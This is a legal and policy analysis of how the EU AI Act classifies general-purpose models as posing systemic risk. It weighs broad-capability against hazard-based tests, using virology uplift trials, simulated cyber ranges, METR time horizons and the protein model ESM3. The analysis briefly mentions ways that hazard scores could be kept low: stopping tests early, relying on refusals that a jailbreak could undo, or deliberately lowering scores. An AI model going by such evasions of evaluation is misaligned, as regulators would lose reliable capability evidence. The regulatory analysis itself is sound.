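Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, offer a legal argument that would make evidence of hazard necessary for classification. They read Article 51 together with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), and conclude that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also pose a risk that meets that definition. They concede that Article 51(1) seems at first to make high-impact capabilities sufficient. But they argue that the Act would then treat any model among the most advanced as posing systemic risk even if it posed none, for example because its guardrails were nearly perfect.

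If the Act compares hazardous capability, reasoning and coding scores alone could never justify classifying a model as posing systemic risk, because they would establish only that the model is advanced. Someone would also have to show what harm the model could do.

The text of the Act counts against comparing hazardous capability. Under Article 51(1), a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions", and the first condition requires only high-impact capabilities. Under Recital 111, a model likewise "should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities". In its Guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as classified from the moment it meets either condition.

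The Guidelines also reject the guardrails example. The Commission does not accept a provider's safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, because it considers that the model still poses risks that someone must keep assessing and mitigating. It acknowledges that a model with high-impact capabilities may exceptionally pose no systemic risk, and Article 52 lets a provider argue this. But the provider has to prove that exception, and the Act does not require the Commission to prove systemic risk as an extra condition.

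Supporters of a hazard comparison can accept all of this, because they don't need a second condition if the first one already concerns hazards. If "high-impact capabilities" means abilities that lead to grave harm, a model that matches the frontier in those abilities meets Article 51(1)(a), which is sufficient under the words "any of the following". The reply to Hacker and colleagues shows that high-impact capabilities are enough for classification, but it doesn't settle which capabilities those are.

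### Risks "specific to" the most advanced models

The second part of Hacker and colleagues' argument is more useful to the hazard view. Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and they distinguish three ways to read that phrase.

The definition could mean that a whole category of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. Help with cyberattacks would then not qualify if older models can also provide some. Older models can contribute at least a little to most of the harms people worry about, so under this reading the definition might cover very little.

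Another reading is that the level of risk must be specific. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so the same kind of risk can be much greater with one model than with another. Suppose an older model raises an amateur's chance of a successful attack by one percentage point. If a new model raises it by ten points, most of the risk is specific to the new model, even though older models pose the same kind of risk. If the new model raises it by 1.1 points, the risk is not specific to that model, no matter how many attacks take place.

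The widest reading requires only that the most advanced models have the capability, even if other models have it too. Producing text would count, and so would the false statements and discriminatory content that come with it.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails because it fits the Act's definition of risk and recital 110, in which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. They would prefer a more open formulation, but they reject the widest reading because Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted. They also point to the Code's narrower list of capabilities and to the passages of the Guidelines that connect systemic risk with the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter take a similar position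 in a statement that the European Commission published with it. They wanted the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

This reading gives the hazard view its best argument. Whether a risk rises markedly at the frontier depends on how much more the most advanced models help an attacker than less advanced models do. Evaluators can't infer that difference from reasoning scores unless someone has already shown that the scores rise and fall with that help. Someone has to test both the most advanced models and less advanced ones for the hazard itself.

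Hacker and colleagues themselves dislike that a severe risk does not count if older models pose it to about the same degree. Their examples include the sexualised fake images that people make with image models well behind the frontier, and recurring failures of older AI in banking. Hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are hard to count as a systemic risk because more advanced models tend to produce fewer of them. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow argument for counting them, which is that people may be more likely to believe and act on an advanced model's errors. They also object that a model can leave the systemic-risk class merely because newer models appear.

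They want the Act to separate two questions that it now treats as one: what counts as a systemic risk, and which providers have duties under Article 55. In their view, the definition of systemic risk should no longer depend on the most advanced models. The legislature could then openly set practical limits on who has the duties, such as an amount of training compute, a benchmark score, a release date or a minimum company size. They do not propose a hazard benchmark, and they criticise the Code for leaving fundamental rights out of its four specified risks. A comparison confined to those four risks would also omit fundamental rights, so supporters of a hazard comparison can use their reading of "specific to" but can't count them as supporters.

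### Biology: questions and laboratory trials

For each hazard, a regulator would choose a test, run the reference model and the candidate on it under the same conditions, and check whether the candidate does at least as well. Biology has two kinds of test, which measure different things.

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about practical laboratory problems. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must identify every correct one, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except language models and colleagues. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that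 the best models scored around 52% in mid-2026 and experts around 22%.

A test like this is easy to repeat and gives each model its own score, which makes it suitable for comparing models. But it measures what a model knows, and the law is about what people might do with that knowledge.

An uplift trial comes closer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that ranged from basic handling of liquids to growing cells and together modelled the work of producing a virus. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included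 irrelevant ones. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured capability and not safeguards.

Assessors judged each task without knowing which group the participant was in, using a fixed criterion for success and an easier milestone for partial progress. The baseline was the internet group, so the trial measured only what the models added to a search engine. The main score was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. It was 5.2% with language models and 6.6% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

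Participants in the trial could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it produced no score for any one model. To compare models under the Act, a regulator would need to change the design so that one group used only the candidate model and another used only the reference model. When only about one participant in twenty finishes, those groups would have to be very large to reveal a difference.

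Zhang and colleagues ran a faster trial, in which 57 novices worked at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten alternated between working with and without language models, and the rest worked under only one condition. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, which suggests that a novice trial can understate what a more skilled user would get from the same model.

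*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger trial, with three arms and 527 teams, in which 67 specialists scored the work without knowing which arm it came from. The trial compared uplift with a threshold set for the purpose, whereas Article 3(64) would require a comparison with other models.

These trials don't all measure the same quantity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word specifies neither a study's design nor what the study estimates. A legal rule that compared models by their uplift would have to specify both, including who the users are, what they may use without the model, and whether they are scored on finishing a task or on answering correctly.

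### Cyber: a simulated network

Many hacking tests consist of isolated exercises, such as finding a hidden string on a practice server. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that even expert-level exercises test only single skills, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of connected steps across many machines. It therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range, or practice network for simulated attacks. The range imitates a company's network and divides the attack into 32 steps. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

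The score is the average number of steps a model completes within a fixed allowance of tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. The human baseline is an estimated 14 hours for an expert to complete the company network. In a study of seven models, AISI reported that the average at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 steps for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best single run reached 22 steps, which would take the expert about six hours.

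The model being tested and the reference model must have the same token allowance, because raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Otherwise, a provider could keep its model's score below the reference model's by stopping the test early.

By May 2026, models were completing whole ranges. AISI found that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. If Mythos Preview were the reference model, the gap on The Last Ones would be only weak evidence that GPT-5.5 falls short of parity. Two equally good models that succeed about half the time, given ten attempts each, would differ by at least that much in roughly one comparison in four. The number of steps completed is a finer measure than the number of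 attacks completed, at least until the best models regularly reach the end.

### Autonomy: the time horizon

Loss of control is harder to test, because nobody can stage it as a task and count successes. It would require a model to work for a long time without help, so testers measure that ability instead. METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, expresses it as a time horizon.

METR uses tasks, mainly in software, that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. It times skilled people on them, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time the people took. The time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

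Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

A model with a horizon of four hours and *b* equal to 1 has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour, a 50% chance at four hours and a 20% chance at sixteen. The human baseline is part of the scale, so a regulator could compare two models by their horizons alone. A model with a horizon of three hours would rank below this one.

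The top result on this measure rises quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites METR's estimate that software engineering capability has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model that sets the record in January would have a quarter of the leading model's horizon by mid-September.

Of the tests described here, this one is the closest to a test of broad capability. The tasks are mostly ordinary technical work, and a company choosing a coding agent would want the same score. Supporters of a hazard comparison can reply that a useful ability can still be harmful. But they can't claim that this test measures something the broad benchmarks leave out, because SWE-bench Verified also consists of software tasks that a model must complete alone.

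### From separate scores to one decision

The broad-capability proposal from Hobbhahn and colleagues adds benchmark results together. A hazard comparison shouldn't do this, because a model's weakness at hacking doesn't make its help with a biological attack less harmful. The natural rule is that a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches the reference model on any one hazard, with a separate reference model for each. Under this rule, Y belongs in the class on its hacking score alone, while X belongs only if it matches the reference model in biology or autonomy. The drawback is that one faulty test can decide the outcome, whereas in a sum of six benchmarks the other five would dilute the error.

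Parity with the most advanced models is also an awkward measure of danger. On the mid-2026 virology figures, a model scoring 40% would do nearly twice as well as the experts but fall well short of the frontier at 52%. A fixed level of dangerous capability would suit supporters of this view better, but the European Commission rejects that reading in its Guidelines and expects the level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve".

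The human baseline partly solves the problem of where to end the group of most advanced models, because it gives the Commission a reason to choose a particular cutoff. The Commission could, for example, count every model that outperforms expert virologists. The cutoff would then be near 22% instead of 52%, and the model that scored 40% would be in the group. But the expert score stays fixed while models improve, so the group would gradually include many models that nobody would call the most advanced.

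## The case for using both, and which models each test would catch

A broad comparison leaves out Model Y despite its hacking score. A model with outstanding general ability would be missed by a hazard comparison if nobody yet knows how to test for its dangers. Using both comparisons seems the obvious way to catch these models, and one of the six studies in the Joint Research Centre's collection recommends it.

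*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" framework, in which classification draws on both general capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks. It proposes using both because a very capable model need not be dangerous, and a model well behind the frontier may still help someone carry out a cyberattack. Another study in the collection covers a third criterion, reach.

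To limit the cost, Vanschoren arranges the tests in two tiers. Every general-purpose model takes the first tier, a set of general benchmarks and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated chats with a user. A model that scores below a set minimum and raises no red flags is generally exempt from further testing. The rest go on to targeted safety tests, for example on cyber offence or biological weapons. Models intended for a high-risk domain, such as medical diagnostics or critical infrastructure, take these tests whatever their score. A multidisciplinary group of experts would set the minimum.

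The first tier has no quick check for hacking or biology, which matters for a model like Y. In the earlier example, Y scored 55% on reasoning and the best model 80%. If the minimum is 50%, Y goes on to the hacking tests, which reveal its strength. If the minimum is 60%, Y is exempt and nobody runs those tests. The omission is odd, because Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature and tests for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage. Adding a short hacking exercise to the first tier would close most of the gap.

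### Both required, or either sufficient

Vanschoren recommends basing classification on "a combination of" high-impact general capabilities and demonstrated harmful propensities, but doesn't specify whether a model needs both or only one. The phrase most naturally means both. However, Vanschoren also values safety benchmarks because they can identify harmful models that are not among the strongest. Those models lack high-impact general capabilities, so a rule that requires both could never classify them. The word "trigger" also suggests that either is enough.

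When the tests disagree about a model, as they do about X and Y, requiring both tests excludes it and accepting either includes it. Adding a hazard test to a broad capability test can therefore only shrink the class of systemic-risk models if both are required, and only enlarge it if either is enough.

The choice between requiring both tests and accepting either also affects how often the rule misclassifies models. Suppose each test misses one dangerous model in ten and wrongly flags one harmless model in ten, and that the errors are independent. A rule that requires both would miss 19% of dangerous models and flag 1% of harmless ones, while a rule that accepts either would miss 1% and flag 19%. In practice the errors would overlap, since a provider that deliberately lowers one score would probably lower the other, but requiring both would still miss more dangerous models and flag fewer harmless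 ones.

Supporters of a broad first filter argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than including a harmless one. If so, that favours classifying a model as posing systemic risk when it meets either test. Vanschoren worries about both mistakes, and warns that an overly broad label could burden smaller companies in particular. That burden is a stronger reason to make it easy for harmless models to leave the class than to require both tests for entry, because a dangerous model that failed either test would then escape assessment altogether.

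### Refusing is different from being unable

Another weakness of the safety half of the proposal is that many of the benchmarks Vanschoren cites measure how a model tends to behave, whereas the Act compares capabilities. AI Luminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable responses. Many models fail more than 10% of the time. Vanschoren also cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, on topics such as social bias, toxic content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

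Suppose testers send 100 requests for help with a cyberattack to each of two models. A frontier model refuses 98 and answers the other two with plans that would work. A small model refuses 60 and answers the other 40 with nonsense. The small model scores far worse on a refusal benchmark, although only the frontier model could help an attacker.

Some of the cited tests do measure ability. METR's time horizon is one, and CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta, belongs to a field that covers both offensive skill and a model's readiness to misuse its tools. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model tries to persuade another to hand over money, which takes some skill. But the study doesn't separate these tests from the refusal tests. It lists "facilitating cyberattacks" among dangerous propensities, though facilitating an attack also requires ability.

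A dual test that fits Article 3(64) would therefore pair the general benchmarks with tests of hazardous capability run with the model's safeguards switched off. Refusal rates should be considered under the mitigation duties in Article 55.

### Five models and four rules

The table below applies four rules to five kinds of model. The broad test compares a model's overall score with that of a reference model. The hazard test checks whether a model with its safeguards off matches the frontier on at least one listed hazard. Both tests use the current frontier.

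| Model | Broad test | Hazard test | Both required | Either sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model with hazardous material removed from its training data | In | Out | Out | In |
| Sub-frontier model that is strong at hacking | Out | In | Out | In |
| Specialised biology model | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Frontier model with excellent safeguards | In | In | In | In |
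| Last year's frontier model, now overtaken | Out | Out | Out | Out |

A rule that requires both tests catches only the frontier model with excellent safeguards, and only if the hazard test measures ability. If the test were a refusal benchmark instead, the model would be rated safe and would not be classified as posing systemic risk. Developers of the strongest models could then escape the duties by training them to refuse, even though a single successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusals) would expose the same abilities.

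The hacking model is the best argument for classifying a model as posing systemic risk if it meets either test. But someone would then have to run hazard tests on models that trail the frontier, and there are many more of these than frontier models. Simple early checks reduce that work but don't eliminate it.

The "Out" for the first model in the table assumes that the provider removed material on every listed hazard and that the removal worked. If the provider removed only the virology papers, the model might lag in biology but still lead in hacking, which would be enough to put it in the class.

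The basis of comparison also affects how the European Commission would treat the removal. In its Guidelines, the Commission strongly advises providers who deny that their model has high-impact capabilities to submit any relevant information, including how they curated the training data. If the comparison is of hazardous capability, the removal is evidence that the model lacks the relevant capability. If it is of broad capability, the model still has high-impact capabilities, and its provider would have to argue that it poses no systemic risk despite them. The Commission doesn't accept mitigations as an argument at that point, and the removal looks much like one.

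Supporters of a rule under which either test is enough have to decide whether a model that enters the class on broad capability alone can leave it. If it can leave once the provider shows that it lags on every hazard, then with perfect tests the class would end up with the same members as under a hazard test alone. The rules would still differ in who has to prove what. For a model below the compute threshold, a pure hazard test requires someone to show the danger before the duties begin. Under the combined rule, a high general score is enough to start them, and a model with inconclusive hazard results stays in the class.

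Article 52(2) also requires a provider that wants its model out of the systemic-risk category to show that the model presents no systemic risks, which is harder than showing low scores on a list of hazards. A provider whose model lags in hacking and biology would still have to address harms that no existing benchmark covers. Protection against unlisted harms is one of the main attractions of a broad comparison, and the combined rule can therefore keep some of it.

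### ESM3 and the requirement to be general-purpose

ESM3, a protein-design model from the company EvolutionaryScale, never gets as far as either test. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines this example in detail.

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, which largely determine what they do. To train ESM3, its developers converted the sequence, structure and function of billions of proteins into tokens, hid some, and had the model predict them. Given a partial description of a protein, the model can now fill in the rest. In one demonstration, according to Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers used it to design a fluorescent protein. They tested 96 candidates, found a dim one unlike any known protein, and used it as the starting point for 96 more. The best of these was about as bright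 as natural fluorescent proteins, although its sequence was only 58% similar to that of the closest known one.

The largest version of ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and took slightly more than 10^24 floating-point operations to train. That is about ten times the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and about a tenth of the threshold at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities.

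Qureshi and colleagues assess the danger with a biorisk chain, which divides a biological attack into stages. Their version has seven, from forming the intention, through designing and testing an agent, to releasing it. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven easier. Modest help at several stages can make an attack much more likely to succeed, because the attacker has to succeed at every stage. If each stage had a 50% chance of success, the whole attack would have about a 0.8% chance. Raising four of the stages to 75% would increase that to about 4%, or five times as high.

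Other researchers doubt that such tools add much real-world risk. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published evidence and found no known case of anyone causing real harm with a biological AI tool. They point out that these tools often perform poorly outside simulations, that training data is scarce and expensive, and that an attacker would still need laboratory skills, equipment and materials. If they are right, at least one of the stages in the arithmetic above that ESM3 doesn't help with is very hard. If that stage has a 1% chance of success instead of 50%, ESM3 still makes an attack five times as likely, but the chance rises only from about 0.016% to 0.08%.

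Nobody has measured these probabilities. Qureshi and colleagues call their ratings subjective and base them on ESM3's documentation rather than experiments. Peppin and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk from future models, and ask for studies that follow the whole chain. On this evidence, it would be equally hard to show that ESM3 poses a systemic risk today or that it doesn't. An assessment under Article 55 is meant to resolve that kind of uncertainty.

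Qureshi and colleagues base their mapping on a small open version of ESM3 because a malicious user could download it and run it without supervision. The larger versions run only on the developer's servers, behind safety filters. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data on viruses from the open version's training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. Qureshi and colleagues don't discuss this removal, so their ratings may be too high for the version they chose.

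Under the Act, the danger ESM3 poses matters only if the model counts as general-purpose. It fails the Commission's indicative criterion because it takes in and produces descriptions of proteins instead of language or images. The Guidelines focus on language because, they say, no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. Their examples of models outside the scope include one trained specifically to model physical systems.

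The Act itself is less clear. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts), should be considered general. Even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained this way. But the examples in recital 99 are models that generate text, audio, images or video. As Qureshi and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't say whether many different tasks within one field amount to a "wide range of distinct tasks".

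They also overstate how close the open version, the smallest ESM3, comes to meeting the Commission's criterion. They assign it 1.07 × 10^24 operations, well above the threshold of 10^23, but that figure is for the version with 98 billion parameters. At the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, training the small model once on all 771 billion tokens listed on its model card would take about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The open version therefore fails the compute part of the criterion as well as the language part.

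But the criterion is only indicative. The Guidelines allow that, in exceptional cases, a model can be general without meeting it, so the Commission could bring ESM3 within the Act without rewriting anything. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that it do so and then designate ESM3 as posing systemic risk, which Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences would support. They would also have new Guidelines recognise generality within a specialised field. Their other options are to amend the Act so that the Commission can designate dangerous models that aren't general-purpose, or to rely on other laws, such as export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

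Even if ESM3 were treated as general-purpose, a rule that required both tests would exclude it, because it can't process exam questions and would score nothing on the general benchmarks. A hazard test could include it, on its own or under a rule where either test is enough. The virology questions that evaluators use for language models wouldn't work, though, since they are written in English. The Commission would need a test of protein design and a reference model to go with it, which might well be ESM3.

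Although Peppin and colleagues are sceptical about the present danger, they recommend paying more attention to models built or adapted for biology than to general-purpose models as a whole. The Act does the opposite, because a model must be general-purpose before it can be classified as posing systemic risk. A chatbot with a modest knowledge of biology meets that requirement, while a model trained on billions of proteins does not.

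A language model that operates ESM3 for a user is a different case, because the language model is general-purpose. The Guidelines list expected tool use among the facts that may bear on a model's capabilities, so evaluators could test the two together and count the result towards the classification of the language model. This would cover a novice who needs help to use ESM3, but not an expert who downloads it and runs it directly.

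### Models that the frontier leaves behind

The overtaken model meets none of the four rules, because both tests compare it with the current frontier, however they are combined. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem".

Model Y completed 63% of the hacking exercises when the best general model completed 60%. If next year's best general model completes 90%, Y will no longer match the frontier, but it will still be able to break into the same networks unless their owners have improved their defences.

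The chairs of the Code's safety chapter, who want the duties to cover only risks specific to the frontier, are less troubled by this. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the compute threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold, consider thresholds based on capability, and give providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk. They think it should be possible to remove the systemic-risk classification from a model that has fallen behind the frontier.

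Which side is right about an older model depends on what an attacker would otherwise use. If better models are freely available, the older one adds little risk, and supervising it would achieve little. But if the newer models have strong safeguards and copies of the older one are already on thousands of computers, the older one may be the best an attacker can get. Article 3(64) doesn't account for this, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones regardless of who can use them.

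Hacker and colleagues add that the definition becomes vague when progress stalls, because it is unclear which of many similar models are the "most advanced". They contrast this with the Digital Services Act, whose heaviest duties are not limited to the most advanced platforms, so a large platform keeps its status even if a rival overtakes it.

Models may leave the class more slowly than the definition implies. Under the Guidelines, the Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. The Guidelines provide for later reassessment of models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII, but describe no similar procedure for models that entered through the compute presumption and have since fallen behind. The Commission could extend this approach by never revisiting its judgment at notification while a model stays on the market. Last year's leader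 would then remain in the class, but a new model with the same abilities, released today, would be left out.

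## What Annex XIII and the classification procedure favour

Model Y was trained with less compute than the threshold, so the Commission could be sure of bringing it into the class only by designating it. Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it designates a model. They are the Act's most detailed guidance on what makes a model comparable to the most advanced ones. The table follows the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, and adds the basis of comparison each criterion supports.

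| Criterion in Annex XIII | Basis it supports |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Broad |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Broad, unless "quality" includes subject matter |
| (c) Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | Broad |
| (d) Kinds of input and output, with thresholds for each kind | Mostly broad, with one hint of a hazard |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities | Mostly broad, but open to hazard tests |
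| (f) Reach among businesses, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Neither |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Neither |

### Size, data and compute

Parameters, data and compute are close to being one criterion counted three times, because anyone who knows two of these figures can work out the third. At six operations per parameter for each training token, a version of Y with 70 billion parameters and 4 × 10^24 operations must have trained on about 9.5 trillion tokens.

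All three figures tend to rise with general ability, but none shows what Y was trained on. Criterion (b) refers to "quality", which engineers normally use for text that is accurate, varied and free of duplicates, and the Annex's example of a measure is a count of tokens. A regulator could still read "quality" as covering how much of the data concerns a dangerous subject, which gives supporters of a hazard comparison a weak argument.

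### Kinds of input and output

Criterion (d) concerns modalities, the kinds of data a model takes in and produces, such as text or images. It refers to "state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". The Commission would therefore compare an image generator with other image generators, and the best one might be at the frontier for its modality even if it could not answer any physics questions.

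This is awkward for proposals to give all models a single overall score, like the one from Hobbhahn and colleagues, but it does little to support the hazard view. A threshold for image models would presumably cover image generation in general, not the forging of identity documents in particular.

The same criterion also covers the specific type of inputs and outputs, and gives biological sequences as its example. The drafters probably had dangerous biology in mind, since they could have chosen music or satellite photographs instead. Qureshi and colleagues propose designating ESM3, and this criterion would be the natural ground for doing so. But it describes the data a model handles, not what the model can do with it. A model that reads wheat genomes to help plant breeders fits the description as well as one that can redesign a virus. Working with biological sequences is therefore a good reason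 to test a model for biological hazards, but it doesn't show that the model is hazardous.

### Benchmarks, autonomy and tools

Only criterion (e) deals directly with what a model can do. It covers "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities", including the number of tasks the model can do without additional training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to.

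The number of tasks a model can do and its ability to learn new ones are measures of breadth, and Y would do poorly on both. Autonomy and tools are relevant whether the Act compares broad or hazardous capability, because a model that can work for hours at a command line is more useful both to a software company and to someone attacking one. In an FAQ answer about AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, although it calls its views on agents preliminary. If one such factor can be decisive, a model doesn't have to be broadly capable to be designated.

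The word "including" also leaves the list open. AISI's test on a simulated company network is an evaluation of capabilities in the ordinary sense of the phrase, so the text as written would allow the Commission to use Y's result.

### Reach

The last two criteria concern a model's reach rather than its capability. Suppose 15,000 European companies have registered to use a customer-service model that is far from the frontier in both reasoning and hacking. The Annex presumes that this model has a high impact on the internal market, but not that it poses a systemic risk, so the Commission would still have to weigh its reach against the other criteria.

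Counting registered users is a sensible way to estimate how many people a model's errors could affect, but a poor way to estimate the risk of misuse, because an attacker would probably prefer a model that anyone can download without registering.

### What the Annex leaves out

No criterion in Annex XIII mentions weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control, although recital 110 discusses these harms when explaining why the class of models with systemic risk exists. Supporters of a broad comparison can fairly infer that the legislature chose to have the Commission identify these models by size, breadth and reach instead.

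The inference has a limit, because the Annex doesn't mention reasoning, mathematics or coding either. Under capability it lists only breadth, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools, and it leaves the choice of evaluations to the Commission. Ignoring hacking tests because the Annex doesn't mention hacking would, by the same reasoning, mean ignoring mathematics tests too.

The harder problem for the hazard view is how to weigh the criteria. Under recital 111, the Commission should make an "overall assessment" of them. Y has unremarkable parameters, data and compute, handles ordinary text, and does few things well. Against this, the Commission would have one excellent result under criterion (e). The Annex assigns no weights, so the Commission could decide that this result outweighs the rest. But it would have to explain why, and Y's provider could challenge the explanation in court.

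The Commission could make such a decision easier to defend by amending Annex XIII. Article 52(4) empowers it to do so through delegated acts "by specifying and updating the criteria". An amendment stating that evaluations under criterion (e) include tests of offensive cyber capability would fit that description. A new criterion on help with weapons would be more doubtful, because it would add to the list instead of specifying or updating the existing criteria. The EU treaties also bar delegated acts from changing the essential elements of a law.

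No such amendment seems close. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) cites an internal document in which the Commission gave the criteria for designating systemic-risk models a lower priority for the year. Procedural rules for general-purpose models were among the priorities. The EU has since adopted rules on how the Commission opens and closes proceedings that may end in a fine.

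### Whether the Annex can guide Article 51(1)(a)

Annex XIII, according to its opening words, is for determining whether a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a). Strictly speaking, it doesn't govern whether a model meets Article 51(1)(a) itself, so a provider could object if the Commission treated the Annex as a definition of high-impact capabilities.

Annex XIII can still be evidence of what "high-impact capabilities" means. The Commission needs to know what those capabilities are before it can decide whether something is equivalent to them. It would be strange to judge equivalence by breadth and autonomy if high-impact capabilities consisted of something else. Criterion (d) also uses the term, in referring to thresholds "for determining high-impact capabilities".

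The Commission's practice supports the same conclusion. Paragraph 35 of the Guidelines lists the information that providers should submit if they deny that their model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission asks for benchmark results, the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, data curation, training techniques, modalities, expected tool use and expected context length (how much material the model can handle at once). Paragraph 39 adds compute. Together, the two paragraphs cover most of criteria (a) to (e).

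Neither paragraph includes reach, which makes sense because a model doesn't become more capable when more companies sign up for it. But recital 111 allows thresholds and benchmarks to "take into account" how a provider will place the model on the market and how many users it may affect. The recital therefore separates capability from reach less strictly than the Guidelines do.

On the whole, this favours the broad view. The Commission asks for nearly everything an engineer would want to know to predict a model's general strength, but not for results from an uplift trial or a simulated network. Providers may submit such results, because the Commission invites any other information relevant to capabilities. Whether they would change the outcome depends on the basis of comparison, which the Guidelines don't specify.

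### What "capabilities or an impact equivalent" adds

The Commission may designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". Point (a) mentions capabilities but no impact, so the phrase doesn't quite make sense as written. It most likely means that a model may belong in the class if its effects are as large as those of a model with high-impact capabilities, even if its capabilities are lower.

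"Impact" could simply mean reach. Recital 111 refers to a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", and criterion (f) has similar wording. On this reading, the word covers the customer-service model with 15,000 business users but not Y.

Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk, supports a wider reading. Under that definition, a significant impact on the Union market can result from reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on such things as public security. Y could have such an impact with very few users, because one successful attack on a hospital network might be enough. The wider reading is better because it relies on a binding definition, and because the words "due to its reach" in criterion (f) would be unnecessary if reach were the only source of impact.

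"Equivalent" capabilities are harder to interpret. If "equivalent" meant the same capabilities at the same level, designation would seem pointless, because a model that had them would already meet Article 51(1)(a). EU courts try to avoid readings that leave a provision without effect, so supporters of a combined test can argue that the word covers capabilities that differ in kind but matter as much, such as Y's skill at hacking.

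However, the provision would have a purpose even if "equivalent" covered only capabilities of the same kind. A model can match the frontier in every respect and still fall below the compute threshold, for instance because its developer found a more efficient way to train it. Its provider would have no reason to notify anyone, but designation lets the Commission act anyway. The word may still cover capabilities of a different kind, but it does not have to.

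Recital 111 complicates the comparison further, because under it the Commission may designate a model with capabilities or an impact equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold". The Commission would then judge equivalence against models trained with more than 10^25 operations, many of which are less capable than the most advanced models. If several of them score about 55% on the reasoning questions, as Y does, the Commission could designate Y on its broad capability alone. That would be hard to defend, because the providers of those other models could try to leave the class by showing that they lag behind the leaders, and Y shouldn't be easier to designate just because it used less compute.

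Paragraph 42 of the Guidelines offers some support for using different bases for the two conditions. The Commission may accept a provider's rebuttal and later designate the same model under Annex XIII. This would make sense if a rebuttal concerned broad capability and a designation could take account of hazards. But it would also make sense if the Commission only wanted to be able to act when a model gains users or proves more capable than its provider forecast.

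### "Strong predictors" in recital 111

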